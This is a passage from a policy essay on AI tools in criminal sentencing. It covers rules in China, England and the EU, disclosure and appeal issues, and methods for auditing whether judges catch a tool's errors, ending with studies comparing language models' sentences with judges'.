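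China's Supreme People's Court took a similar position in a 2022 opinion on AI in the courts. Software may only assist, its output serves as a reference, and the judge decides and bears the responsibility. Judges may also refuse the software's help or stop using it at any time. In Jiangsu, the software's alerts weaken that freedom by discouraging departures. The opinion also calls for software that responsible bodies can test and understand, but testing it doesn't show whether a judge checked its output.

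In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, issued on 9 October 2026, allows AI to support judicial decisions but not to replace them. Scottish Legal News reports that AI may not determine outcomes or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) reports that the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. A steering group led by the judge responsible for AI must also assess each tool before anyone uses it.

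A duty to check is more than Virginia requires, but it doesn't give judges the means to check. Properly verifying a summary of a 300-page file means reading the file, which is the work the software was supposed to save. The English pilots examined how much human checking the tools need, so the judiciary has at least considered this burden. The steering group vets the software, but published accounts don't mention anyone reviewing the judges' checks.

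The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) also covers clerks, judicial assistants and other support staff. This is sensible because staff members had used AI in preparing the two withdrawn US rulings.

### Which court tools the EU treats as high-risk

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring that a judge be able to check the software. It places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include tools that help courts research facts and law or apply the law to a case. Recital 61, part of the Act's preamble, bases this classification on the risk of bias, errors and opacity.

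The European Commission, the EU's executive, has published examples. Those for courts are in the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, while the European Commission's *Law Enforcement* covers risk scores:

| What the tool does | Commission's view |
|---|---|
| Estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending for a criminal court | High-risk |
| Drafts the reasoning or decision in a judgment | High-risk |
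| Suggests a decision based on the outcomes of similar cases | High-risk |
| Improves the style of a judgment that the judge has written | Exempt |
| Compares the judge's draft with the file and lists facts it doesn't address | Exempt |
| Collects and sorts convictions and probation reports for a case file | Exempt |
| Builds a chronology from the evidence | Not high-risk |

The exemptions cover narrow procedural tasks, preparatory tasks and improvements to work that a person has already finished. They don't apply to tools that profile people, so risk scores don't qualify. The third example closely resembles the sentence recommendations in Malaysia and China, although the Commission doesn't mention sentencing there.

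A court can't avoid the high-risk rules by limiting a drafting tool to simple cases. The Commission classes software that drafts small-claims decisions as high-risk because drafting is so close to the decision itself. This classification fits the earlier finding that simple cases may get the least checking.

The exemption for comparing a draft with the file is useful because it can give a judge a fact to consider without a number to anchor on. She could choose her sentence first, and the software could then point out that she hadn't mentioned the defendant's drug treatment. The exemption applies only if the software leaves her to decide what that fact means.

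The Commission's position on chronologies is harder to defend. It reasons that a tool that builds a timeline organises the evidence without evaluating it. But the tool has to choose which events to include, and a judge who relies on the timeline won't notice if it omits, for example, four months of treatment. The Commission accepts that a tool that selects the key arguments from a transcript may be high-risk, and selecting events seems too similar to justify such different duties.

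Some of the tools in this field may not count as AI. Under the Act, an AI system has to infer from the input it receives how to produce its output. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), not every automated decision-making system meets this definition. A short points scale with fixed weights, like many American risk scores, might fall outside it. The definition could therefore exclude the tools that researchers have studied most, even though a judge can trust such a scale too much just as easily as an AI system.

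The guidelines are stricter about general-purpose chatbots. A provider can't avoid the high-risk rules with a disclaimer if its marketing promotes high-risk uses. A court that turns an ordinary chatbot into a tool for drafting criminal sentences may also take on the provider's duties. However, the guidelines are still a draft, and even the final version would not be binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

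### What the Act demands of oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk tools so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a tool must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret and override its output, stop the tool, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

These requirements cover a judge's power to depart from the recommendation and part of the knowledge she needs to do so. They don't guarantee her extra time or facts that the tool lacked. They also apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", which lets providers do less.

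How much Article 14 achieves will depend on what "effectively" means. On a weak reading, a provider complies by explaining the tool, adding an override button and warning the judge about automation bias. The experiments with the Wisconsin warnings suggest that this would catch few errors. On a stronger reading, a tool does not comply if trained judges using it as intended still can't spot its mistakes. This reading suits the article's purpose of preventing or reducing harm, but it would be difficult to apply. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that clear standards for effective oversight are still missing and that testing compliance will be complex.

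Being aware of automation bias also does little to protect a judge against anchoring, which the article doesn't mention. A judge who distrusts the software and rejects its recommendation can still be influenced by the number it recommended.

Article 14 requires a second check for only one kind of tool, remote biometric identification, such as a camera that matches faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though national or EU law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Sentence recommendations don't need this confirmation. The difference is only partly justified. People can check a face match by eye and can't check a prediction of reoffending that way, but a second judge could still notice a missing fact or a wrong entry.

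### When the European rules start

The EU has postponed its high-risk rules for courts' AI tools from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. An October 2026 update to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) confirms the new date.

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one official standard, on quality management, and were still developing the others. A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the law, so the standard on oversight could matter more in practice than the wording of Article 14.

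The deadline for tools already in use may be even later. The Commission's draft guidelines, written before the amendment took effect, set it at 2 August 2030 for public authorities' existing systems. A European court that buys a sentencing tool today therefore can't assume that anyone has tested it against Article 14.

### When a score counts as the decision

A European ruling on credit scores may give defendants another argument. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after the German credit agency SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her, the agency described its method in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret, adding that its customers made the actual decisions.

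The EU's general data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly affect someone. It also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind such decisions. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the loan applicant, OQ, would have had no right to that information from SCHUFA, the agency that produced the credit score. The lender couldn't have supplied it either, because it didn't know the scoring formula.

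The EU's Court of Justice closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the SCHUFA ruling. It held that producing a credit score can itself count as the decision if others draw strongly on the score. The court relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of this finding.

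The judges did not consider criminal courts. Criminal justice mostly falls under a separate EU data protection directive, which has its own limits on purely automated decisions. Its wording is similar enough that a defendant could make the same argument, but it is uncertain whether it would succeed.

He would first have to show that judges draw strongly on the score. That would be hard in Virginia, where judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations for diversion. Catalonia's prison officials, who rarely disagree with the risk ratings, look more like SCHUFA's customers. But a high agreement rate wouldn't prove that the officials draw strongly on the ratings, because they might have reached most of the same conclusions unaided.

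A defendant who won might also gain little. National law can authorise automated decisions if it provides safeguards, which usually include human intervention. A sentencing court already has a judge, and that judge may have failed to check the score. Information about the formula would be more useful, particularly if the formula is secret, as COMPAS's is, but it isn't clear that the criminal justice rules give defendants the same right to it that OQ had.

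### How the rules compare

| Rule | A person decides | The judge can check | Someone verifies the checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia's statute (2025) | Yes | No new requirement | No |
| China's opinion (2022) | Yes | Software should be understandable | Covers the software, not the judge |
| *Loomis* in Wisconsin (2016) | Yes | Inputs and warnings, but a secret formula | Only through an appeal |
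| England and Wales (2026) | Yes | Duty to review all output | Covers the software, not the judge |
| EU AI Act (from December 2027) | Power to override | Yes, where "appropriate and proportionate" | Second person for biometric matches only |

If nobody routinely verifies the judge's review of an AI tool's output, that task falls to the defence and the appeal courts. They can do it only if they know that the judge used a tool and what it produced.

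### Telling the defence

The defence is more likely to see a risk score than an AI-written draft. Loomis could read his score in the background report, and the first Malaysian defendants heard the recommendation in court. But the two Californian counties require disclosure only if AI wrote the entire document.

Witnesses in England may soon have to disclose more about their use of AI than judges do. In October 2026 the Civil Justice Council, an official advisory body, recommended that witnesses and experts declare any use of AI in their statements and reports, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026). The first AI guidance for judges, from December 2023, said that they don't generally have to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment. The difference is arguably justified, because a judge gives reasons that the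 parties can challenge. But if a judge relies on an AI summary that left out a fact, her reasons won't mention that fact either, and the defence won't know why.

The AI Act will help somewhat. Article 26 will require courts and other users to tell people when a high-risk tool assists in a decision about them, although police and similar uses follow separate rules. Article 86 adds a right, with some exceptions, to a meaningful explanation of the tool's role in the decision. Neither article requires that the defence see a recommendation before the judge passes sentence.

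The timing of disclosure matters most for short sentences. A lawyer who sees the tool's inputs at the hearing can correct a wrong drug weight in a few minutes. If she learns of the mistake afterwards and an appeal takes six months, a defendant with a ten-month sentence may already have served more than half of it. A court could reasonably let judges leave spelling corrections undisclosed, but a tool that proposes a sentence, drafts the reasons or summarises the evidence can change the outcome, so the defence should see its output in time to respond.

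### Reasons for following the recommendation

Rules on when judges must give reasons often treat agreement with the recommendation as the default, as Virginia's guidelines and Mohd Nizam's proposal for New Zealand do. *Loomis* is better in this respect because it requires independent reasons even from a judge who agrees with the score.

Even a rule requiring independent reasons has a weakness, because the offence and the defendant's record can justify almost any burglary sentence. A judge can therefore add such reasons to a sentence that the score determined. A more demanding rule would require her to name the most important fact that the tool didn't take into account and explain why it did or didn't change the sentence. If she found no such fact, she would have to say so, which would give the defence a specific claim to contest.

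Generative AI could also write this explanation. A court could make that less likely by having the judge explain the point aloud at the hearing, where the defence can respond. She might still read from a prepared text, but she would have to hear the defence's response.

### What an appeal court can review

An appeal court usually asks whether the sentence is lawful and whether the judge considered the relevant facts. As the Malaysian appeals showed, this review doesn't reveal how far the software influenced the judge. In the earlier example, a recommendation of 36 months moved a judge from 24 months to 30. If 30 months is within the normal range for the offence, an appeal will probably fail.

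The result could be different if the court had kept the judge's provisional sentence, the recommendation and the tool's inputs. The appeal judges could then ask what justified the additional six months. She might have a good reason, such as that the recommendation alerted her to a conviction she had overlooked. If her only reason was that the software recommended a longer sentence, they would have grounds to reconsider it.

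The Chubut judges' objection applies here, because a provisional sentence is part of a judge's private deliberations. Judges who expected appeal lawyers to read it might also record a cautious figure. A court could meet most of this objection by giving the defence the recommendation and the inputs but keeping the provisional sentence sealed unless an appeal court asks for it. Some judges would still be tempted to be cautious.

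### Suing the judge

Many rules require a human decision on the grounds that the judge is accountable for it. In the United States, that accountability does not include paying damages. In August 2026, the Tom's Hardware article *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* reported on *Phillips v. Parlade*, a case in the federal district court in Nevada. Phillips alleged that a state judge had left the whole decision in his case to AI and used no human judgment.

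American judges are immune from civil suits over their judicial acts, even mistaken or malicious ones. The exceptions are non-judicial acts and acts taken with no jurisdiction at all. Phillips argued that both exceptions applied, because an order produced entirely by AI was not a judge's ruling and the judge had no power to delegate it.

Judge Gloria Navarro rejected both arguments. To decide whether an act is judicial, courts ask whether judges normally perform it, whether it took place in chambers, whether it concerned a case before the judge and whether the judge acted in an official capacity. Issuing a ruling in a pending case meets this test no matter how the judge reached the ruling. Navarro didn't decide whether the state judge had used AI or whether the state judge was allowed to.

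Without the immunity, anyone who lost a case could allege that the judge had used a chatbot and sue, and judges might choose the rulings least likely to provoke a lawsuit. The immunity leaves appeals and professional discipline available. But an appeal court or a disciplinary body needs evidence of what the judge did, and a defendant who never learns that the judge used AI has no reason to ask for it.

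## How a court can test whether its safeguard works

Appeal courts and disciplinary bodies need evidence of what a judge did with a tool's advice, so the court has to collect that evidence while handling the cases. The easiest thing to count is how often judges override the tool, but this is a poor measure of whether they catch errors.

### Why the override rate misleads

In a hypothetical year, two courts each receive 500 recommendations from the same tool, 50 of them wrong. The judges in each court override 50, so both courts report an override rate of 10 percent.

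| | Tool alone | Court A | Court B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 0 | 5 | 40 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 0 | 45 | 10 |
| Errors left at the end | 50 | 90 | 20 |

Court A's judges overrode 10 percent of the wrong recommendations and 10 percent of the right ones, which is what they could expect from choosing cases at random. They missed 45 errors and added 45 of their own. Court B's judges overrode 80 percent of the wrong recommendations and about 2 percent of the right ones. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as this kind of signal detection problem, in which an overseer can miss an error or raise a false alarm.

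The table assumes that overriding a wrong recommendation corrects it, but a judge who rejects a recommended 36 months and imposes 30 would still be wrong if the right sentence was 24. If only a quarter of Court B's 40 overrides of wrong recommendations led to the right sentence, its judges would fix 10 errors and add 10, and the court would do no better than the tool alone.

A real court doesn't know which recommendations are wrong, so it has to review a sample. Fifty cases drawn at random from the 500 would contain about five wrong recommendations. If the judges had overridden four of the five, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of errors they catch would run from 28 to 99 percent.

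Reviewing all 50 overrides and a random 100 of the 450 agreements works better. Reviewers would find 45 bad overrides and about 10 missed errors in Court A, compared with 10 bad overrides and about 2 missed errors in Court B. The overrides alone would be enough to tell these two courts apart, but reviewers also need to check agreements, because judges who override only the most blatant errors can get every override right and still miss nearly all the errors. Even with this sample, the total number of missed errors would be quite uncertain. If reviewers found two in the 100 agreements, there could plausibly be anywhere from two to nearly 30 in all 450.

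### Recording the judge's own view

In the audit, the judge first writes down a provisional sentence, before she sees the recommendation. The experiments on timing suggest that this does little to improve the final sentence, but it lets the court measure the tool's influence. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes people who abandon a correct first answer for bad advice from those who keep it, and people who accept good advice from those who refuse it. If the first answer already matches the advice, nobody can infer that the person relied on the advice.

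Having participants answer before they see the AI's advice is standard in research. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI at the right times, and 20 of them used this method. But 20 of the 22 studies used novices, so there is little experience of using the method with professionals.

For prison terms, the court can calculate what *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls the "weight of advice", which is how far someone moves from their initial answer towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. A judge who goes from 24 months to 30 after seeing a recommendation of 36 has a weight of one half. Whether the judge moved too far or not far enough depends on whether the right term was 24 months or 36.

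Next, the court needs to log every case, including the tool's version and inputs, its recommendation, both of the judge's sentences and her reasons. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, recommends logging overrides and the reasons for them in its guide *Human review*. But the errors that judges miss are all in cases where they agreed with the tool. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends also documenting the reasons for agreement and auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping.

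The court should also break down the log by type of recommendation, because an overall override rate would hide differences between types. In its work on automated hiring, the ICO found that managers could review a successful candidate's application properly but reject a low-scoring one with a click. A judge might likewise study every recommendation for probation but approve prison terms with little scrutiny.

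### Cases without the tool

The court should also withhold the tool from a random share of eligible cases, as the Dane County bail trial did. In these cases the judge's first answer is the real sentence, whereas a judge who expects advice may record a rough provisional figure. These cases also let the court check whether the tool makes sentences for similar offences more alike, which is often why courts buy it.

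If a court withholds the tool in only a small share of cases, it may not be able to detect the tool's effect. Suppose sentences for an offence have a standard deviation of six months, and the court withholds the tool in 100 of 1,000 cases. The difference in average sentence between cases with and without the tool then has a margin of error of about 1.2 months either way, so the court could easily overlook a tool that adds a month to every sentence. Withholding it in half the cases cuts the margin to about 0.7 months.

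A court with enough judges could check whether seeing a tool only some of the time changes how judges respond to it. It would give some judges the tool in half their cases and others in nine tenths. Raji and Liu point to labour market experiments with a similar design, which give help to a larger share of job seekers in some groups than in others.

### Training files with known errors

Judges should also work through training files in which the court has planted errors. The errors should be indisputable, such as a misplaced decimal point that turns 0.07 grams into 0.7, a stranger's conviction on the defendant's record, or a recommendation above the legal maximum. The court can also plant a clinic's letter about a fact the tool ignores. This tests only whether the judge notices the letter, since judges may disagree about how much it should count.

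The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy watchdog for EU institutions, describes a precedent from medicine in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In a 2023 study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their level of experience.

Most of the test files should contain correct recommendations; otherwise, a judge who rejects everything will get a perfect score. Recording which pages the judge opens also helps. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes detecting a cue from interpreting it. A judge who never opened the laboratory report may need more time or a better screen layout, while one who read it and still accepted the wrong weight may have misinterpreted it.

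Judges will probably catch a larger share of errors in training than at work, because they know they are in training and meet far more errors than usual. They also face no consequences for wrongly overriding the system. The EDPS notes that people may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to be right. If judges miss half the planted errors in training, they probably miss a larger share at work, but a good result is only weak evidence that they catch errors in real cases.

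### A panel in place of a correct answer

The main difficulty remains that there is no agreed correct sentence. The best available substitute is a blind panel. For example, five judges who don't use the tool could read a sample of real files without seeing the tool's recommendation or the sentence imposed, and each write down a sentence before discussing the case.

Suppose the panel members choose 12, 14, 18, 20 and 26 months for the case in which the recommendation moved the judge from 24 months to 30. Her provisional sentence was within the panel's range, but the recommendation and her final sentence were outside it, which is a reason to look closely at why she changed her sentence. If the tool had moved her from 15 months to 18, both within the range, the panel could not tell whether the change was an improvement.

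A sentence outside the range isn't necessarily wrong either. If a sixth judge from the same pool sentenced the defendant, she would be as likely as any of the others to give the highest or the lowest sentence. Leaving ties aside, she would therefore have a one in three chance of falling outside the other five's range. For a fourth judge compared with a panel of three, the chance would be one in two.

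The court should therefore compare rates over many cases. Suppose 33 percent of provisional sentences, 25 percent of recommendations and 20 percent of final sentences fall outside the range. By the panel's standard, the judges and the tool then do better together than either does alone. If 30 percent of final sentences fell outside the range instead, the court would have done better by copying the tool. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) notes that this three-way comparison is possible only when researchers have the person's own prior judgment.

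A panel's sentence can't be assumed correct, because its members share the habits of their profession. If every judge's sentences for drug possession are a month too long, the panel's will be too, and a tool built on past sentences will look accurate. The panel also works from a file without meeting the defendant, so it needs a recording or transcript of anything said at the hearing that could have affected the sentence.

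The panel can identify factual mistakes more reliably than it can judge the right sentence. Five judges who disagree about the sentence can still agree that the software had the wrong drug weight or that nobody mentioned four months of treatment. An audit should report these mistakes separately, since they don't depend on anyone's view of the right punishment.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

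Before it sees any results, the court should write down which results would make it suspend the tool. The ICO recommends setting the sample size and the acceptable error rate beforehand. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* warns that people can otherwise justify almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible one.

A court might suspend the tool if judges miss more than 30 percent of planted errors, or if final sentences fall outside the panel's range clearly more often than provisional ones. The first rule is unreliable with few planted errors. With 20, judges who really miss 20 percent of errors would fail the test about 9 percent of the time, and judges who really miss 40 percent would pass it about 25 percent of the time. With 100, both risks are below 3 percent if the errors are spread across many different judges and files.

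Someone who did not choose the tool should have the power to suspend it. The court also needs a way to continue sentencing without it, and judges who regularly do so in the comparison cases will find that easier.

### Checking the restriction to simple cases

The court can use the same log to check whether the tool has stayed within its limits. It should compare the charges and other entry conditions in each case with the written rules, and count the excluded cases in which the tool was used anyway. That count should be zero, and the software could enforce most of the rules by blocking recommendations in excluded cases. The court should also record the date, reason and approver for each change to the rules, because repeated changes can extend the tool to 20 offences without anyone breaking a rule.

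Unusual cases that nobody removed are harder to count. A reviewer has to read the files for relevant facts that the form leaves out, then check whether anyone removed those cases from the tool's scope. In the earlier drug possession example, 40 of 1,000 cases had such a fact, so a random sample of 100 would contain about four. Reviewers can find more by starting with files that include a medical letter or a long defence submission, but they still need the random sample to estimate how common such cases are.

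The blind panel can also show that a case wasn't simple, whatever the charge, if its members' sentences range from probation to two years in prison. The panel reads the whole file, so it can catch such a case even when the tool's form leaves out the unusual fact.

The court should also track how many minutes judges spend on each case, and compare this with the time they spend on cases without the tool. An average can mislead, because a judge who spends 4 minutes on each of 90 cases and 40 minutes on each of 10 has an average of 7.6 minutes, which describes none of them. The shortest times are more informative, since nobody reads a 60-page file in two minutes. Long times are weak evidence of careful review, because a judge may have left the file open while doing something else, and a required minimum time would give her a reason to do so. Sending some of the fastest cases to the panel is better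 than setting a minimum.

### The Council on Criminal Justice's method

The most detailed published method for this field is the *AI User Decision Framework* (2026) from the Council on Criminal Justice, an American think tank. An agency using it works through five phases, from defining the problem to reassessing the tool after adoption. In September 2026 the council added three worked examples, which Roberts (2026) introduces in *Critical Case Studies*. They cover software that drafts police reports, general-purpose AI for public defenders, and a tool that classifies prisoners. All three uses are hypothetical, and none involves a judge or sentencing.

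A court can still apply the framework to a sentencing tool. The court must first say what problem the tool should solve and why a solution without AI, such as clearer sentencing guidelines, wouldn't work as well. Any influence on sentencing probably makes the tool a "substantial risk". The court then judges the likely benefit. If the benefit is also substantial, the court may go ahead with all the safeguards. If it is low, the advice is generally to avoid the tool. Virginia's risk score might well fail this test, since it reduced neither imprisonment nor reoffending. A tool that mainly saves time would also have trouble passing, because efficiency gains for an organisation count for less under the framework when other people bear the risks.

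For tools that pass, the Council on Criminal Justice recommends independent validation, a pilot of at least six months, a full reassessment every year, and written conditions for suspension. A new use or population should trigger another assessment, so Malaysia's expansion from two offences to 20 would have required one.

The framework leaves out most of the audit described above, including provisional decisions, random cases without the tool, planted errors and a blind panel. It calls for decision logs, but these need to give reasons only when someone overrides the tool. It also calls for agencies to publish their override rates, which would be 10 percent for both Court A and Court B. Six months would have been too short to detect the change in Virginia, where the tool's influence faded only after the first two years, although yearly reassessments might have detected it.

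### What an audit costs

A full audit can use up most of the time the tool saves. If the tool saves 50 minutes in each of 500 cases, the court gains about 417 hours. If five panel judges each review 150 files and spend half an hour per file, the review takes 375 hours. Provisional sentences also take time.

A court can test its safeguard in less time. A panel of three needs 225 hours, though its range is less reliable. The court could also require provisional sentences in only a random fifth of cases. Pooling courts that use the same tool saves the most, because 150 files give almost as precise an estimate for 5,000 cases as for 500, while the time saved is ten times larger. But a pooled result can hide poor performance at one court if the others do well.

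Pooling would also help with expertise. *AI in Criminal Justice* (2026), a Stanford publication, warns that under-resourced courts lack the technical knowledge to evaluate these tools rigorously. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* suggests starting with a checklist and running an experiment only if the results are unclear. A checklist takes little work, but Court A could easily pass one, because its judges may have had the training, read the warnings and had an override button on every screen.

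### Judicial independence and fairness to defendants

Measuring how judges respond to a tool can also pressure them to follow it. Court presidents should therefore not see individual results or use them in promotion decisions. An outside auditor could publish figures for the whole court and give each judge her own in private. Figures for a court with two judges would still identify individuals, so the auditor should combine the figures from small courts.

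The drawback of this protection is that a court average would hide a judge who regularly makes things worse, and the bail research found large differences between judges. If her results stay poor after feedback and training, the auditor could recommend that she work without the tool. That would not punish her for any particular sentence, and it might improve her decisions.

A court should plant errors only in training, using closed files with the names removed. In a live case, a judge who missed the error could send someone to prison based on a false drug weight. Even if a clerk were ready to correct the error, the defendant might plead guilty after hearing the false recommendation. The court should tell judges in advance that some training files contain errors, but not which ones.

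Withholding the tool at random affects real defendants, some of whom may complain, as Hamid Ismail did in Malaysia, that the court is treating them unequally. But a random draw at least gives everyone the same chance of either procedure, and neither group is clearly worse off as long as nobody knows whether the recommendations improve sentences. The court should tell defendants about the comparison.

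An audit of real cases will eventually find a mistake that affects someone still in prison. If the panel finds that the software used the wrong drug weight, the court should tell the defence at once. If the panel only prefers a shorter sentence, the court should not reopen the case for that reason, since a third of ordinary sentences would fall outside the panel's range. To catch mistakes in time for defendants serving ten months, the panel would have to meet every few weeks, because an annual review could come after they had served the whole sentence.

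## The case for and against keeping the final decision with a judge

An audit may show that a court's judges miss most of the tool's errors. The court could then drop the tool, follow it without a judge's review, or keep both the tool and the review because the judge matters for reasons other than accuracy.

### Green's case against relying on judges

Ben Green of the University of Michigan studied 41 documents for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, including laws, bills, official guidance and the *Loomis* ruling. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, 14 emphasize that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green concludes that none of these approaches offers reliable protection, because most research suggests that people can't do the checking expected of them.

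A ban on solely automated decisions changes little in court, where a judge already signs every sentence. Discretion helps only if judges reject the wrong recommendations and keep the right ones. The documents that ask for meaningful involvement don't define it, but they suggest that reviewers must be free to disagree with the software, understand it and weigh everything relevant. Judges are already free to disagree. In the studies Green cites, explanations of predictions didn't help people use them better, and sometimes made people trust wrong predictions more. A risk score also makes it harder to weigh everything relevant, because it draws attention to risk. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, judges, law students and lay people gave risk more weight relative to other considerations after seeing a score.

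Green also points out that agencies buy software because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions. This argument is weaker when a judge has new facts, such as the clinic's report in the burglary case, because she doesn't have to predict better than the software in general.

Green's second objection is that the promise of a human check makes a bad tool acceptable. Wisconsin's justices had doubts about the accuracy and fairness of COMPAS, and they relied on the judge's discretion to address them. Green argues that if they wouldn't have allowed the score without a judge, they needed evidence that a judge makes it safe. He also finds their reasoning circular, because they valued the score for its potential to improve sentences but upheld Loomis's sentence because the score hadn't changed it.

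The evidence on human oversight is less one-sided than Green suggests. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection, not sentencing, in which staff used an algorithm to help decide which families to investigate. Their decisions had smaller gaps by race, ethnicity, gender and socio-economic status than the algorithm's would have had on its own, though this doesn't prove that they made fewer mistakes. About a tenth of the bail judges described earlier did better than their algorithm.

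*Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI's unreliability isn't enough to justify human oversight, since a person might do no better. By the same logic, judges' unreliability isn't enough to justify removing them. Green accepts this and doesn't want algorithms to decide alone.

### Blaming the judge for the system's errors

Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because a facial recognition system misidentified him. Green recounts that all three companies behind the system blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. The chief himself said the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green thinks the chief and the companies were more responsible than the detective because they had chosen to put such a system into use.

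A magistrate could end up in the detective's position. Suppose a clerk types 0.7 grams instead of 0.07, the software recommends 14 months instead of 10, and the magistrate signs after four minutes. Her name is on the sentence, but her superiors set her caseload and the vendor designed a screen that doesn't show the drug weight.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes one test of responsibility, called tracing, which is whether a system's behaviour can be traced to someone who understood it and could influence it. The magistrate could influence the sentence but couldn't see how the software had arrived at its figure, and the people who understood the software had no part in the case.

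The judge is partly to blame, since she could have asked for the laboratory report, but blaming her doesn't have to excuse anyone else. The objection is strongest where the rules make the judge the only responsible person, as China's do. A court can weaken the objection by writing down in advance who is responsible for entering the data, validating the tool and giving judges enough time.

### Approval before anyone uses the tool

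Green would put the main safeguard earlier, before an agency adopts a tool. He would ban some uses, including facial recognition by the police. For other high-stakes uses, the agency would have to show in writing that the tool is accurate, fair and open to inspection, and that an algorithm can help with the decision. It would also need experiments, first with lay people and then with practitioners, showing that people can oversee the tool. The public or an elected body would approve or reject the plan. Since 2018, Cambridge, Massachusetts, has similarly required city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

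Green gives software a smaller role in decisions that need more individual discretion. Sentencing usually needs a lot of discretion, so Green would have judges use a tool only if it were trustworthy and had demonstrably improved their decisions. COMPAS would fail this test because its formula is secret.

For decisions that need little discretion, however, Green would let a trustworthy algorithm decide mostly or entirely on its own, and he warns that too much human involvement could make the results worse. This is awkward for courts that restrict the tool to simple cases and also leave the final decision to a judge, because the better they select simple cases, the harder it is to justify the judge's review. But Green demands more of a tool when the stakes are higher, so no tool might ever be trustworthy enough to decide prison terms alone.

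Approval in advance can't replace review of individual cases. A city council can reject a bad tool, but it won't notice that one defendant has spent four months in treatment. Politicians may also prefer a harsh tool, and their approval could give it more legitimacy than a judge's signature does. The main advantage of Green's plan is that the people who choose the tool have to defend it in public. Early publicity of this kind helped the critics in Taiwan.

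### Would sentences be better without the judge?

Someone who accepts Green's evidence could also decide to remove the judge and keep the tool. Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, call this the "Awful Human Argument" and reject it. For the opposing view, they quote the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who contends that algorithms can eliminate noise, or "unwanted variability in judgments". On this view, judges' overrides bring back some of the noise.

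*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (Gazal-Ayal, Elyoseph and Solomon, 2026), a University of Haifa study, seems to support Sunstein. It compared the sentences given by 123 retired judges with those given by GPT, Gemini and Claude in two fictional cases involving rape and violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did, and every model deviated less from the judges' average than the judges themselves did. Gazal-Ayal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the correct sentence, but they argue that a model that deviates less from this average than the judges do is also closer to any plausible correct answer.

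A model can be closer than individual judges to the judges' average sentence and still be further from the right one. Suppose five judges choose 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years for the same case. Their average is 8 years, and they differ from it by 2.4 years on average. A model that always chooses 10 years differs from it by only 2, so it beats the judges on this test. A fixed answer of 8 years would get a perfect score without anyone reading the case. But if the right sentence is 6 years, the judges are wrong by 2.8 years on average and the model is wrong by 4.

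The result would be stronger evidence if judges' errors were mostly random, because sentences that were too long and too short would then cancel out and leave an average close to the right sentence. Errors that judges share don't cancel out, so this test has the same weakness as the blind panel.

Solove and Matsumi's argument that inconsistent bias does less harm than consistent bias is only partly convincing. A consistent bias can reach every defendant in the country, but it is also easier to find in an audit, and a single change to the software might remove it, which is not possible with the biases of a hundred different judges.

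The Haifa comparison also removed the judges' main advantage over models, which is that they can learn new facts at the hearing, such as a clinic's report. In a fictional case on paper, judges and models have the same facts. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether a judge should be able to override a model when she has information it lacks.

### How consistent and unbiased the models are

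The order of evidence shouldn't affect a decision, but it affects both people and language models. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) asked two models to rate the probability of guilt from 1 to 10 in six simplified Polish criminal cases, which an earlier study had given to judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and lay people. The table shows how much higher the average rating was when the incriminating evidence came last instead of first. In some versions of the experiment, people and models also gave a rating halfway through the evidence.

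| | One rating, at the end | Extra rating halfway |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | 1.23 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

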